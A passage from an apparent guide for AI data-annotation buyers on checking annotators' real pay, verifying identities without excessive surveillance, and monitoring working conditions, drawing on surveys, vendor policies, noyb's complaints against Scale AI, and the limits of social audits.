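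The gap does prove that the price did not secure a decent wage. An extra dollar an hour in take-home pay for the lowest-paid agents would have raised their earnings by about three quarters and cost 8% of the contract price, before tax. OpenAI's reply is right about who ran the payroll, but OpenAI had agreed to the price and could have asked how much of it would go to wages.

The same uncertainty affects the *AIMS.au* estimate that the vendor for this modern slavery dataset received at least $18 an hour. The team was a more careful buyer, because it included specialists in human rights and modern slavery and made the vendor accept clauses on fair compensation and subcontracting. It still had to infer that the annotators' wages were fair, and it asked the vendor for a better figure.

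The team's belief may well be right, but the $18 price cannot confirm it, because annotators' wages could vary widely at that price. If they received the same share of the price as Sama's workers did, they would take home between $1.90 and $2.88 an hour. If they received two thirds, roughly the share of revenue that Mercor reportedly pays its contractors, they would get $12. This vendor's share may differ from both. The two shares are also not directly comparable, since Sama runs offices while Mercor's contractors can work at home on their own computers.

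The *AIMS.au* project also had to redo about 1,000 statements after the team found patterns of errors in the first questions. If a vendor pays annotators by the statement and treats such work as unpaid correction, their effective pay falls but the buyer's estimate of it does not change.

### What vendors advertise and what annotators earn

Advertised rates are the easiest figures to find, and some are very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that collects vacancies from many vendors, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026.

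Annotators' pay depends heavily on the vendor. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares vacancies open to people in the United States. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category mixes very different jobs, which may explain part of the gap. In red teaming, a narrower category, AfterQuery advertised $150 and Mercor $50. A buyer therefore can't use a market average to infer what its own annotators earn. The advertised rates also come with no guaranteed number of hours, and a board of mostly remote vacancies will miss much of the office work in places like Nairobi.

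Surveys of annotators show much lower pay. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. Raymond and colleagues studied people on crowdwork platforms in Egypt.

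| Country | Reported earnings | Working time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Median of $15 an hour | Median of 29 paid hours a week | Federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour |
| Kenya | Most often $200–300 a month | 40–60 hours a week for about half | National average of $540 a month |
| Egypt | Average of $1.22 an hour, or $58.76 a month | Average of 12.3 hours a week | Minimum wage of about $147 a month |

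The American median hourly rate covers only paid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid when there were no tasks. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another three hours without pay averages $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, the average falls to $11.76. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

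In Kenya, $250 a month for 50 hours a week would be about $1.15 an hour, though this is only a rough illustration because people who worked longer hours tended to earn more. The survey also found no consistent link between pay and exposure to graphic content, even after allowing for hours and experience. A buyer that pays a vendor extra for disturbing material should not assume the annotators receive the extra money.

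The Egyptian figures show that a project can pay more than the minimum wage per hour and still leave annotators earning less than the monthly minimum. Egypt's monthly minimum works out to about 85 cents an hour for a 40-hour week, and the annotators averaged $1.22. Yet their average monthly income from platforms was less than half the minimum because they worked so few hours. Some may have wanted only part-time work, since nearly half had another job. But three quarters said they needed the platforms to pay their bills, and many had very unstable earnings from month to month.

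None of these surveys used a representative sample. The Kenyan researchers found respondents through a data workers' collective, and people who join one may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The surveys also cover different people from the lawyers and physicists in the advertisements. The high advertised rates and the low reported earnings can both be real, so a buyer has to find out which applies to its own project.

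### Choosing a floor across borders

The local minimum wage is the easiest pay floor to look up and the hardest for a vendor to refuse. Where the law treats annotators as self-employed, the buyer has to require the minimum wage in the contract. That wage may also be too low to live on. A living wage is meant to be enough, but setting one requires estimating local living costs and deciding how many people one wage should support.

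Appen and Fairwork disagreed about that decision for the Philippine office. The foundation that produced the local figure applies it to each earner because nobody can estimate how many earners a family has. In Fairwork's survey, 57% of the annotators worried about their living costs most or all of the time, although their pay exceeded the legal minimum.

Research teams may also have to meet a pay rule set by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its Code of Ethics requires that crowdworkers and contract workers receive at least the minimum hourly rate of the place where they work. Under the conference's submission checklist, as reproduced in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), workers should instead receive at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The checklist attributes this rule to the Code of Ethics, which does not contain it.

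"Data collector" could conceivably mean the worker who gathers the data, in which case the two versions would nearly agree. The more natural reading is the research team, and then they can differ enormously. The following table uses the US federal minimum for an eight-hour day and the minimum in the Philippine region where Appen has its office:

| Floor | US team, Philippine annotators | Philippine team, US annotators |
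|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage where the annotator works | $9.60 a day | $58 a day |
| Minimum wage where the team works | $58 a day | $9.60 a day |
| Living wage where the annotator works | Depends on the local estimate and the household it assumes | Depends on the local estimate and the household it assumes |

Under the checklist's wording, the American team would have to pay six times the Philippine minimum. The Philippine team could pay its American annotators about $1.20 an hour and still satisfy the checklist, though not the code. A team can satisfy both versions by paying whichever minimum is higher. Neither version helps people who work for credit instead of money. The medical experts who reviewed the questions in *EHRNote-ChatQA* were co-authors and received no pay, so Kim and colleagues answered that the rule did not apply.

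A minimum wage is also a poor guide for skilled work. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians earned an average of 360 to 450 taka an hour, a few dollars. The paper reports that this was 4–30% more than the full pay of a newly recruited government doctor in Bangladesh. Annotation therefore paid at least as well as another job these physicians could take, although an American doctor would probably refuse the rate.

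### For and against paying by location

Many vendors vary pay by country. Appen bases pay on each contributor's "local marketplace" and says it pays above minimum wage everywhere. In its code for the same workforce, however, Appen promises only to "strive" for that, so a buyer should ask which statement Appen will put in a contract.

The main argument for paying by location is that rent and food cost less in some places, so the same standard of living requires fewer dollars. Paying local rates also lets a buyer with a fixed budget offer more people work. If every laboratory had to pay its own country's wages abroad, some would hire at home, and annotators in poorer countries would lose income they want. Another worry is that very high rates could draw doctors and teachers away from jobs their communities need.

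However, annotators in different countries may produce the same labels for the same model, and those labels are worth the same to the buyer. Low local rents also don't make computers and software cheap. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. That is one person's impression and probably an extreme case, but it shows how annotators may see a policy that a vendor calls fair.

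Location-based pay also gives the vendor a reason to move work to the cheapest place, especially when the buyer's price stays the same. If the buyer pays $3.00 an item everywhere, a vendor that pays annotators $1.00 in one country and 40 cents in another gains 60 cents an item by moving the work to the second. The buyer can remove much of that incentive by asking what annotators are paid in each location and agreeing on a separate price for each.

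On balance, the case for location-based pay justifies differences above a living wage, but not pay below one. The living-wage figure is already lower where living costs are lower, so lower costs don't justify paying less than that figure.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* asks development teams whether annotators will receive cash, how the team calculates the rate, and which source it used for the living wage. It also asks whether the calculation includes time spent on training, reading instructions, and finding and reviewing tasks, and whether annotators are paid for all the work they complete. A rate card covers only some of these points. Each check below is stronger than the last because it covers something the earlier ones leave out.

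1. **The rate card.** This is the vendor's list of what it pays annotators per item or per hour in each place. It supplies the first number in the formula and lets the buyer reject an obviously inadequate offer. It does not show how long items take, how many the vendor rejects, or how much of the time is unpaid.

2. **A timed pilot.** A small trial adds the minutes per item and an early acceptance rate. Without measured times, a precise-looking wage can be little more than a plan. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), four students each received €912.60 for 592 documents. The researchers expected 488 of them to take 4 minutes each and the other 104 to take 10, or about 50 hours in total, and so reported an effective wage of €18.30. If the work had taken a quarter longer, the students would have earned €14.64, less than the €15.21 that the same research group pays student assistants with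 a degree. The team had run a pilot, so its expectation may have been accurate, but the published wage still depends on it. Pilots also miss the waiting time that appears when work runs short.

3. **Payment records.** Records for the real project show what each annotator received, and when, so the buyer no longer has to rely on an average. The buyer has to decide what counts as pay. At Appen's Philippine office, the basic daily rate is 15% above the legal minimum, but 33% above it with allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. Even complete records may omit reading and waiting time.

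4. **Annotators' own reports.** A buyer can ask a random sample how many hours they worked last week, including waiting, and how much money they could actually spend after fees. Only the annotators know both figures. Memory is unreliable, and people may hold back if they think the vendor will see their answers. The buyer should therefore compare the reports with the payment records. If the records show 29 hours and several people independently report 37, the buyer should ask the vendor about the missing eight.

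A small team can do all of this with a dozen people in the pilot and ask the same questions again a month later. It should also agree beforehand on what happens if pay turns out too low. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) hired annotators on Prolific, a crowdwork platform popular with researchers. It offered $12 an hour, based on an estimate of how long the work would take, and increased the payment when the work took longer.

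A buyer that pays through a vendor can arrange the same correction, but the vendor has to pass the money on. The buyer could recalculate the item rate after the first pay period, pay the vendor for the shortfall, and check the next payment records to see whether annotators received it. Annotators would then not have to campaign for an increase, whereas Google's raters at Appen campaigned before they won one.

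## Checking who was recruited, and what the checks cost annotators

Payment records show which account received the money, but they don't show whether the account's owner did the work. A buyer that pays for judgments from people in Spain may be getting them from someone in Kenya, who may receive less than half of what the vendor pays out. Vendors try to prevent this with identity checks and monitoring software, which intrude on honest annotators' privacy and occasionally cause them to lose pay.

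### How vendors recruit

Many annotators find the work through an advertisement. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an article by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes how John saw one for Outlier, Scale AI's marketplace for experts, when he was about to begin a PhD in literature. Others go through a recruiter and an AI interviewer, as Katya did at Mercor. Applicants usually take tests in their subject or language as well, and may have to take another for a new project.

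Much of the sign-up process is automatic. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people join platforms such as Outlier. They enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, supply identity and tax documents, and connect a payment account, usually PayPal. The account is then "ready to task".

A "business partner" can also set up an annotator's account under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) and Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers a similar marketplace called Meridial. The partner may then have access to the account information and control over it. Invisible gives a staffing agency as an example. A vendor might not think of such a partner as a subcontractor, so a buyer should ask separately who can open accounts.

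A buyer can also compare the job advertisement with what annotators experienced, without using personal data. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report accusing Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work.

Checks continue after recruitment. Scale AI's policy provides for face and identity checks at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on some Outlier projects, software also captures the annotator's screen about once a minute and occasionally records video. The captures can include other browser tabs, notifications and private messages. Invisible may record the whole screen, measure keyboard and mouse activity, and use the webcam to track the annotator's eyes.

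### What the buyer learns about the pool

A buyer normally receives totals by country, language and qualification, like those NVIDIA published for its project. These help the buyer see whether the pool of annotators suits the task, but they are only as accurate as the records behind them. If 50 people in Nairobi work through Italian accounts, the vendor will honestly report 50 annotators in Italy.

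Vendors seldom give clients a list of annotators' names, although their policies would often allow it. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allowed the company to share personal data with clients to show that it had confirmed someone's identity. Scale AI's 2025 policy allows sharing for that purpose and to match people with projects, and the data it lists include names, locations, work experience and other résumé details. Invisible may give clients names and contact details and, where the client's contract requires it, screen recordings and biometric monitoring data.

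These policies list what a company may share, which can be far more than it usually shares. Still, Invisible's wording implies that a buyer's own contract may be a reason for some of the monitoring. A research team worried about surveillance should check what its own procurement or security department has asked for before questioning the vendor.

### When someone else does the work

Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Canada or Italy is worth more than one in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people trading such accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Some sellers offered whole accounts, while other registered owners kept theirs and split the earnings with a "tasker" who did all the work.

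In one experiment, the reporters posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, began to open an Outlier account with their Spanish phone number. He used a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. In a second experiment, they paid $100 for an account and received nothing, so at least some sellers in this market cheat buyers.

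In the second experiment, the reporters posed as an account owner and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One said that a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%. Another supplied dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he used. Outlier's former sister platform, Remotasks, had left Kenya in March 2024, leaving many people there who knew how to do the work but could no longer get it openly.

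One seller claimed his account paid $35 an hour. If that were true, a tasker who received 40% of the pay would earn $14 an hour, while the vendor's records would still show $35. The tasker would also have no contract with the vendor and nowhere to complain.

The reporters didn't establish how common this is. Felix said he obtained ten false accounts a day, but he had a financial incentive to exaggerate. A third Kenyan said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that it detects many false accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that everyone must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the tasks themselves.

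An identity check at sign-up cannot ensure that the account's owner will do the work. A cooperating owner can pass the check with a genuine passport and their own face, then give someone else the password. Repeated checks make this harder, but an owner who lives with the tasker, or can take over the session remotely, may still be available to pass them.

Other kinds of misrepresentation are also well documented. In 2023 Wired reported that a Pakistani teenager had joined the crowdwork platform Toloka by entering a relative's details and using a payment method that matched them. Others in Pakistan and Kenya told the magazine that they had also joined platforms as minors. Tubaro and colleagues found relatives and friends sharing accounts in Madagascar, which is undeclared subcontracting, though those involved may think of it as helping the family.

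Annotators who were properly recruited sometimes have an AI model write their answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. The estimate relied partly on keystroke records, which showed who had pasted in text. The researchers later found that countermeasures reduced the practice but did not end it. Today's models write much better, so the finished text alone is now weaker evidence of who wrote it.

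Vendors' incentives can encourage all this. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, said workers told him about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting. Someone who works for 16 of those hours has less than five minutes per task. Sharing the account or pasting in a model's answers would make the target much easier to reach.

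| Problem | Possible sign in the work | Possible sign in payment records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or shared account | Activity around the clock; sudden changes in speed or style | Often none, because the owner collects the pay and splits it | Irregular hours |
| False location | Mistakes about local language or customs; hours that suit another time zone | Several accounts cashing out to the same wallet | A recent migrant or someone travelling |
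| Under-age worker | Usually none | A payee with a different name | An adult without a bank account who uses a relative's |
| Undeclared subcontracting | Groups of accounts with the same hours, devices or mistakes | Many accounts with one payee | Colleagues who trained together or share an internet connection |
| Answers from an AI model | Long passages pasted in; stock phrasing | Unusually high earnings for the time logged | Someone who drafts in another program |

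These signs justify asking the annotator about them, but not suspending the annotator. They also fail to reveal the most competent impostors. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) examined 38 studies on Mechanical Turk and found that people who disguised their location gave particularly poor answers. But a skilled mathematician in Nairobi who works through an Italian account may give excellent answers, and a buyer that checks only quality will not notice the deception.

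### How many accounts to check

A buyer can learn a good deal by checking a random sample of accounts. Suppose 5% of the accounts in a large pool are not what they claim to be. Each randomly chosen account then has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the probability that 59 in a row are genuine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

> chance of finding at least one false account = 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

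With 58 accounts, the chance is just under 95%. The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of false accounts than on the size of the pool. The buyer needs to check 299 accounts if 1% are false, and 29 if 10% are false. Small pools need somewhat fewer checks. With 5 false accounts among 100, a buyer reaches 95% after checking 45.

If all 59 are genuine, the buyer can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the pool are false. In a pool the size of NVIDIA's, with 6,400 annotators, up to about 300 could still be false. If one of the 59 is false, the buyer knows the problem exists but has only a vague idea of its size, because the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%.

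The calculation assumes that the check catches every false account. If it misses half of them, perhaps because their owners answer the video call themselves, checking 59 accounts gives only a 78% chance of finding a false one. The buyer would have to check 119 to raise the chance back to 95%.

It also assumes that the buyer draws the sample from the full list. If the vendor picks the 59, it can choose people it knows well. Even if the buyer picks them, the sample can be skewed in the same way when the list omits a staffing partner's accounts, which a vendor might leave out honestly because it doesn't regard them as its own.

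A buyer may care more about what share of the data comes from false accounts than about how many false accounts there are. A team that shares an account can keep it running day and night, so 5% of the accounts might produce 20% of the labels. A buyer concerned with the share of data should pick labels at random and check the accounts behind them. In this example, 14 such checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false account.

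Checking a sample is also much easier on annotators than constant monitoring. If each check is a 20-minute paid conversation about recent work, 59 checks take about 20 hours, without recording anyone's screen. But a sample can reveal a problem and does little to prevent one, so a vendor that must keep impostors away from a confidential project has reason to check everyone.

### The complaints against Outlier

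On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers. Rijo reports that noyb represents one worker in each complaint and filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, more than 900,000 people work on the platform, but the complaints do not establish how many people the alleged practices affected.

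The complaints are about tracking, identity checks and unanswered requests for data. Scale AI's own policies confirm some of these practices, but don't show that they are illegal.

| Subject | What noyb alleges | What Scale AI's documents confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers | While people work, tools linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and others receive identifiers and details of the pages they open | Scale uses cookies and tracking pixels and shares personal data with advertising networks for marketing |
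| Session recordings | Up to 19 trackers follow workers, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds | A separate tool captures screens on some projects; Scale says it cannot record keystrokes that don't appear on the screen |
| Biometric checks | The verification company Persona repeatedly demands identity documents and face videos without explanation, in breach of EU rules | Scale and Persona repeat the checks, measure faces and may keep the results for two years after a person's last activity |
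| Requests for data | Four workers asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer | People may have a right to see their data |

The evidence for the session recordings comes from DiPLab, a Paris research group. According to Bot Mutiny, DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replaying a whole working session. DiPLab has relevant expertise, but it also supported the complaints, and no regulator has yet tested its findings.

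According to Rijo, Scale AI told The Register that the complaints were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. Popular AI reports that Scale also said verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay. Scale added that contributors start the screen recorder themselves, and that the company does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

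Scale emphasises consent, but as Popular AI points out, its notice on screen monitoring relies on a different legal ground, the company's "legitimate interests". That ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Contributors may refuse monitoring, but then cannot do paid work on projects that require it. Scale says they can still work on other projects, but a contributor who refuses when only a monitored project is available has no paid work from Scale.

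Scale AI's 2025 policy also gives legitimate interests as its ground for verifying identities with facial measurements. These checks raise a harder legal question, because the GDPR normally requires something more, such as explicit consent, when a company uses biometric data to identify people. Scale may have obtained that consent separately, and the policy mentions another way to verify identity "under certain circumstances". The regulators will have to decide whether workers had a real choice.

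The claim that Scale left requests unanswered should be the easiest to check, because it depends on whether Scale replied, although Scale might argue that an exception applied. A company generally has one month to answer and can take two more in complicated cases, so even a request from the end of May would have been overdue by September.

No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November, according to Popular AI. Because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, no single authority leads the case, and the four regulators could reach different conclusions. noyb wants them to fine the company and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

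It helps a buyer to separate these tools by purpose. The market in rented accounts is a serious reason for repeated identity checks, and a screen recorder can help catch people who paste in a model's answers, but an advertising tracker serves neither purpose. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why "LinkedIn or Facebook" should know which tasks people are working on. Buyers could ask the same, since many of them don't let annotators know the client's name. If the allegation is true, details of a secret project may have reached an advertising company that also develops AI.

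### What happens when a check is wrong

Any check that applies to everyone will sometimes flag an honest person. Suppose a vendor checks 6,400 accounts, of which 5% are false, and its software catches every false account but also wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag 320 false accounts and about 122 genuine ones, so more than a quarter of the annotators flagged are honest. If the vendor repeats the check every month and the errors are random, about one in five honest annotators will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

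Programs that detect AI-written text make more mistakes with some groups of writers than others. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that several detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may be better, but a vendor should be able to show how often its detector makes mistakes with writing like its annotators' own.

The consequences of being flagged depend on the vendor. Popular AI reports that, under Outlier's screen-monitoring notice, an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screen capture. Invisible Technologies promises human review before it ends an account or confirms a fraud flag, but it may keep data about banned accounts indefinitely, so a mistaken ban can affect someone for years. A buyer should ask how many people the vendor suspended over identity or fraud, how many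 appealed, and how many it reinstated. If the vendor never reinstates anyone, its appeals process probably isn't working.

### Verifying people without learning their names

A buyer needs to know that each account belongs to one real adult who is in the stated place, has the stated skills and does the work personally, but it rarely needs to know who that person is. Three arrangements can confirm some of this without giving the buyer names, and they work best together.

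The simplest check is to have the vendor give every annotator a code and attach it to each label, along with the hours worked, pay and country. The buyer can then spot an account that is active around the clock and match labels to payment records. It can also draw its sample from the codes in the delivered data, so the vendor can't leave out a staffing partner's accounts. But a code doesn't show whether one person or several use the account, or whether the country is right. It may not be anonymous either. *Mechanical Turk Is Not Anonymous* (Lease and colleagues, 2013) showed that the worker codes Amazon gave buyers could lead to people's public Amazon profiles, some with real names. The vendor should therefore issue new codes for each project and not share the list that links them to annotators.

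An independent checker can verify the identities behind the codes. The buyer selects 59 codes, the vendor gives the matching names to the checker, and the checker meets each person by video. The checker compares the person's identity document with the name on the payment account, asks about a few recent tasks, and tells the buyer only how many people passed and why the others failed. Questions about the work reveal more than a face scan, because an owner who rents out an account may not be able to explain someone else's recent answers. The checker can delete its records once any appeals are over.

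Persona is a separate company, but it works for Scale AI, so its checks don't give a buyer this independence. A checker that the buyer pays has its own conflict of interest if it hopes for repeat business. The checker will also miss an owner who has studied the tasks before the call, and annotators have to show their documents to another company. To limit the burden, the buyer should pay annotators for their time and make sure that anyone who misses a call gets a second appointment instead of being suspended.

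An aggregate attestation reveals the least about individuals. The vendor or checker signs a statement about the whole pool, for example:

> Between 1 and 31 October, 412 people worked on the Project. The Buyer chose 59 of them at random, and we checked each one. Of these, 56 passed, two did not respond to two invitations, and one was sharing an account.

Such a statement is useful only if it explains how the checks worked, because "All annotators are verified" could mean that everyone once uploaded a passport. The buyer cannot use totals to investigate a particular label or account, and has to trust whoever signed the statement. A table by profession and country can also identify people in very small groups, such as a project's only cardiologist in Malta. Combining groups of fewer than ten people reduces this risk but hides some detail.

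Most of the obvious ways to mislead a buyer are closed when the buyer draws the codes, an independent checker meets the annotators, and the buyer receives only totals. An account owner who does some of the work and rents out the account for the rest of the day would still pass. Catching that person would probably require face checks during working hours, and the buyer must decide whether the project justifies imposing those on everyone else. The checks might be justified for a confidential model or a medical dataset, but for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, a paid sample and a close look at the data are usually enough.

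## Monitoring working conditions while the project runs

Conditions can worsen within days of a project's start. Tasks run out, the instructions change, or a time limit that suited the pilot proves too short for the harder tasks that follow. The buyer may see no sign of these problems in the labels. To notice them in time, a buyer needs regular figures on working conditions, most of which the vendor produces, and a way to check them against what annotators experience.

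### A monitoring routine

Starting with the pilot, the buyer should ask annotators which instructions confused them, which tasks took longest, and whether anything upset them. It should pay for the time this takes and ask people who dropped out the same questions, since they may have had the worst experience.

Once the main project starts, the weekly meetings described in the Partnership on AI's draft guidance can reveal problems early. A sudden increase in annotators' questions usually means that the instructions are unclear or people need more training. If tasks take longer than the target allows, the buyer should relax the target.

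The monthly or quarterly meeting on hours and pay should also cover complaints and departures. The buyer should use it to say how much work it expects to send, so that the vendor doesn't have to hire in a hurry or leave people idle. At the end of the project, the buyer can repeat the questions it asked in the pilot and check that everyone, including those who left early, has received their last payment.

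| Figure | Who produces it | What would reveal that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the pilot | Annotators, on a form the buyer writes | People who quit the pilot give a different account |
| Questions, weekly | The vendor's project managers | Questions fall while mistakes increase |
| Time per task, weekly | The annotation software | Times bunch at the limit; annotators report longer ones |
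| Hours and pay, monthly | The vendor's payroll staff | Annotators report more hours or less money; labels arrive outside the recorded hours |
| Complaints, monthly | The vendor and any independent channel | An anonymous survey finds far more problems |
| Departures, monthly | The vendor's personnel staff | Annotators disappear from the data without appearing in the count |
| Changes to instructions, targets and volume | The buyer | The vendor's messages to annotators carry different dates |

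Recorded time per task can understate the work, even though it looks like the most objective of these figures. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that reviewing a video might take ten minutes when the system allowed five, and that only those five were paid. If the log records only paid minutes, the average can never exceed the target. The buyer should therefore ask for the full distribution of times. Genuine times fall on both sides of a target, so a cluster of tasks at exactly five minutes suggests that the system stopped recording before workers had finished.

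The buyer can check the vendor's count of departures if each label carries an annotator's code. Suppose 200 codes are active in March, 150 of them appear again in April, and the vendor reports five departures. The other 45 missing annotators may have moved to another project, gone on leave or lost their access, and the vendor should be able to say which.

A short list of complaints is even harder to interpret. Suppose 40 of a project's 500 annotators say in an anonymous survey that their pay arrived late. If the vendor's records contain two complaints about late pay, the complaints procedure has picked up one case in 20. An increase in complaints the following month could be a good sign, because annotators may have begun to trust the procedure.

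### What audits find and what they miss

For decades, clothing and electronics brands have paid for social audits, which are inspections of working conditions at their suppliers. An auditor typically spends a few days at a workplace reading documents, looking around and talking to workers. This can reveal problems that are visible or leave a record, such as missing contracts or a payroll that omits overtime.

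The records may be false, however. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* summarises a study of 40,458 factory audits, about 45% of which relied on false or unreliable information. In China and India the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so the errors affected the figures an annotation buyer most needs. An annotation vendor's time records come from software, which makes crude forgery harder, but the vendor often controls the software. Auditors who suspect deception also have little power to investigate it, according to AsiaGlobal Online.

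Audits are worst at detecting abuse that someone has to disclose. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 auditors and 23 people from the clothing industry, compares the auditing firm ELEVATE's worker surveys with its audits. In Bangladesh, 30% of surveyed workers said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, while the audits recorded inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported harassment, while 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment. The rates are not strictly comparable because the surveys count workers and the audits count findings, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

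Where auditors interview workers helps explain why audits reveal little about sexual harassment. Human Rights Watch analysed 50 audit reports by six large firms and found that they covered sexual harassment briefly or not at all. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How to fight sexual harassment at work* notes that every worker interview in those reports took place on site. Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and Labor Rights Ruse* (2020) points out that managers and colleagues at the workplace know who is talking to the auditor. An annotator in an open-plan office has the same reason to keep quiet about a supervisor.

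Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when a member of the team had inspected the same supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The study counted only reported violations, so it doesn't show how many any team missed. A buyer still has good reason to choose and pay the auditor itself, send different people each time, and include women in the team.

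Cheap audits leave little time for any of this. One supplier to 70 brands had audits costing between $645 and $3,700 each. By contrast, an auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation at an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the workplace, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Some audit reports are hardly specific to the workplace. Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network's *Bangladesh* describes a sample in which half the reports contained identical language.

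Advance notice of an audit gives suppliers time to coach workers and prepare false documents, and some hire consultants to help them. Surprise visits achieve little when annotators work at home, but an auditor can get a similar effect by picking a past week at random and requesting complete records for that week, due the same day.

Even a clean audit is limited proof of compliance. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2023) reports that Sedex, an organisation behind one widely used audit, says its audit "does not confirm" compliance with legal regulations or industry standards.

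### Hearing from annotators directly

An interview away from managers is the best way to find out how a problem arose. For someone who works at home, that means a call on a personal phone, because the vendor's software may record the computer screen. The main weakness is scale, because a buyer can learn from ten interviews why people work unpaid hours but not how many do.

Anonymous surveys are better at measuring how common a problem is, provided that people believe in the anonymity. Annotators are unlikely to believe in it if the form requires the vendor's login. A low response rate also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 200 annotators answer, and 15 of them report unpaid work. That is a quarter of respondents, but the share of all annotators could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 140 worked unpaid, to 77.5%, if all of them did. The extremes are unlikely, but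 the buyer should always ask for the response rate and try to learn why people didn't answer.

Workers can use a grievance channel to report urgent problems between surveys. The vendor's own channel may fail when an automated system has caused the problem. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had been suspended for "violating community guidelines" and had received what looked like a template reply from the support team. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the suspension lifted. An independent channel should help workers who don't know a manager, but only if the people running it can obtain the records and get an answer from the vendor.

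Unions and workers' associations can spot patterns that are hard to see in individual complaints, and they often stay in touch with people who have left. Their agreements also show what annotators and similar workers want. In 2024, Google Help staff at the outsourcing firm Accenture negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association has begun to write model contracts, according to GIZ. Many projects have no union, and a union represents its members first, whose views may differ from those of their colleagues. A buyer that meets with a union should not pass workers' names to the vendor.

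| Method | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor reports | Trends in hours, pay and staffing | Anything the vendor doesn't record or prefers to hide |
| Announced audits | Missing contracts, payroll errors | False records, harassment, retaliation |
| Interviews away from managers | How and why a problem arose | How common it is |
| Anonymous surveys | How common a problem is | Detail; the views of people who don't answer |
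| Independent grievance channels | Urgent individual cases | Problems of people who don't know or trust the channel |
| Contact with unions | Patterns across projects and over time | Workplaces without members |

A small research team can't afford all six. It would learn more from a five-question anonymous survey each month and a few paid phone calls than from an audit certificate.

### What annotators report

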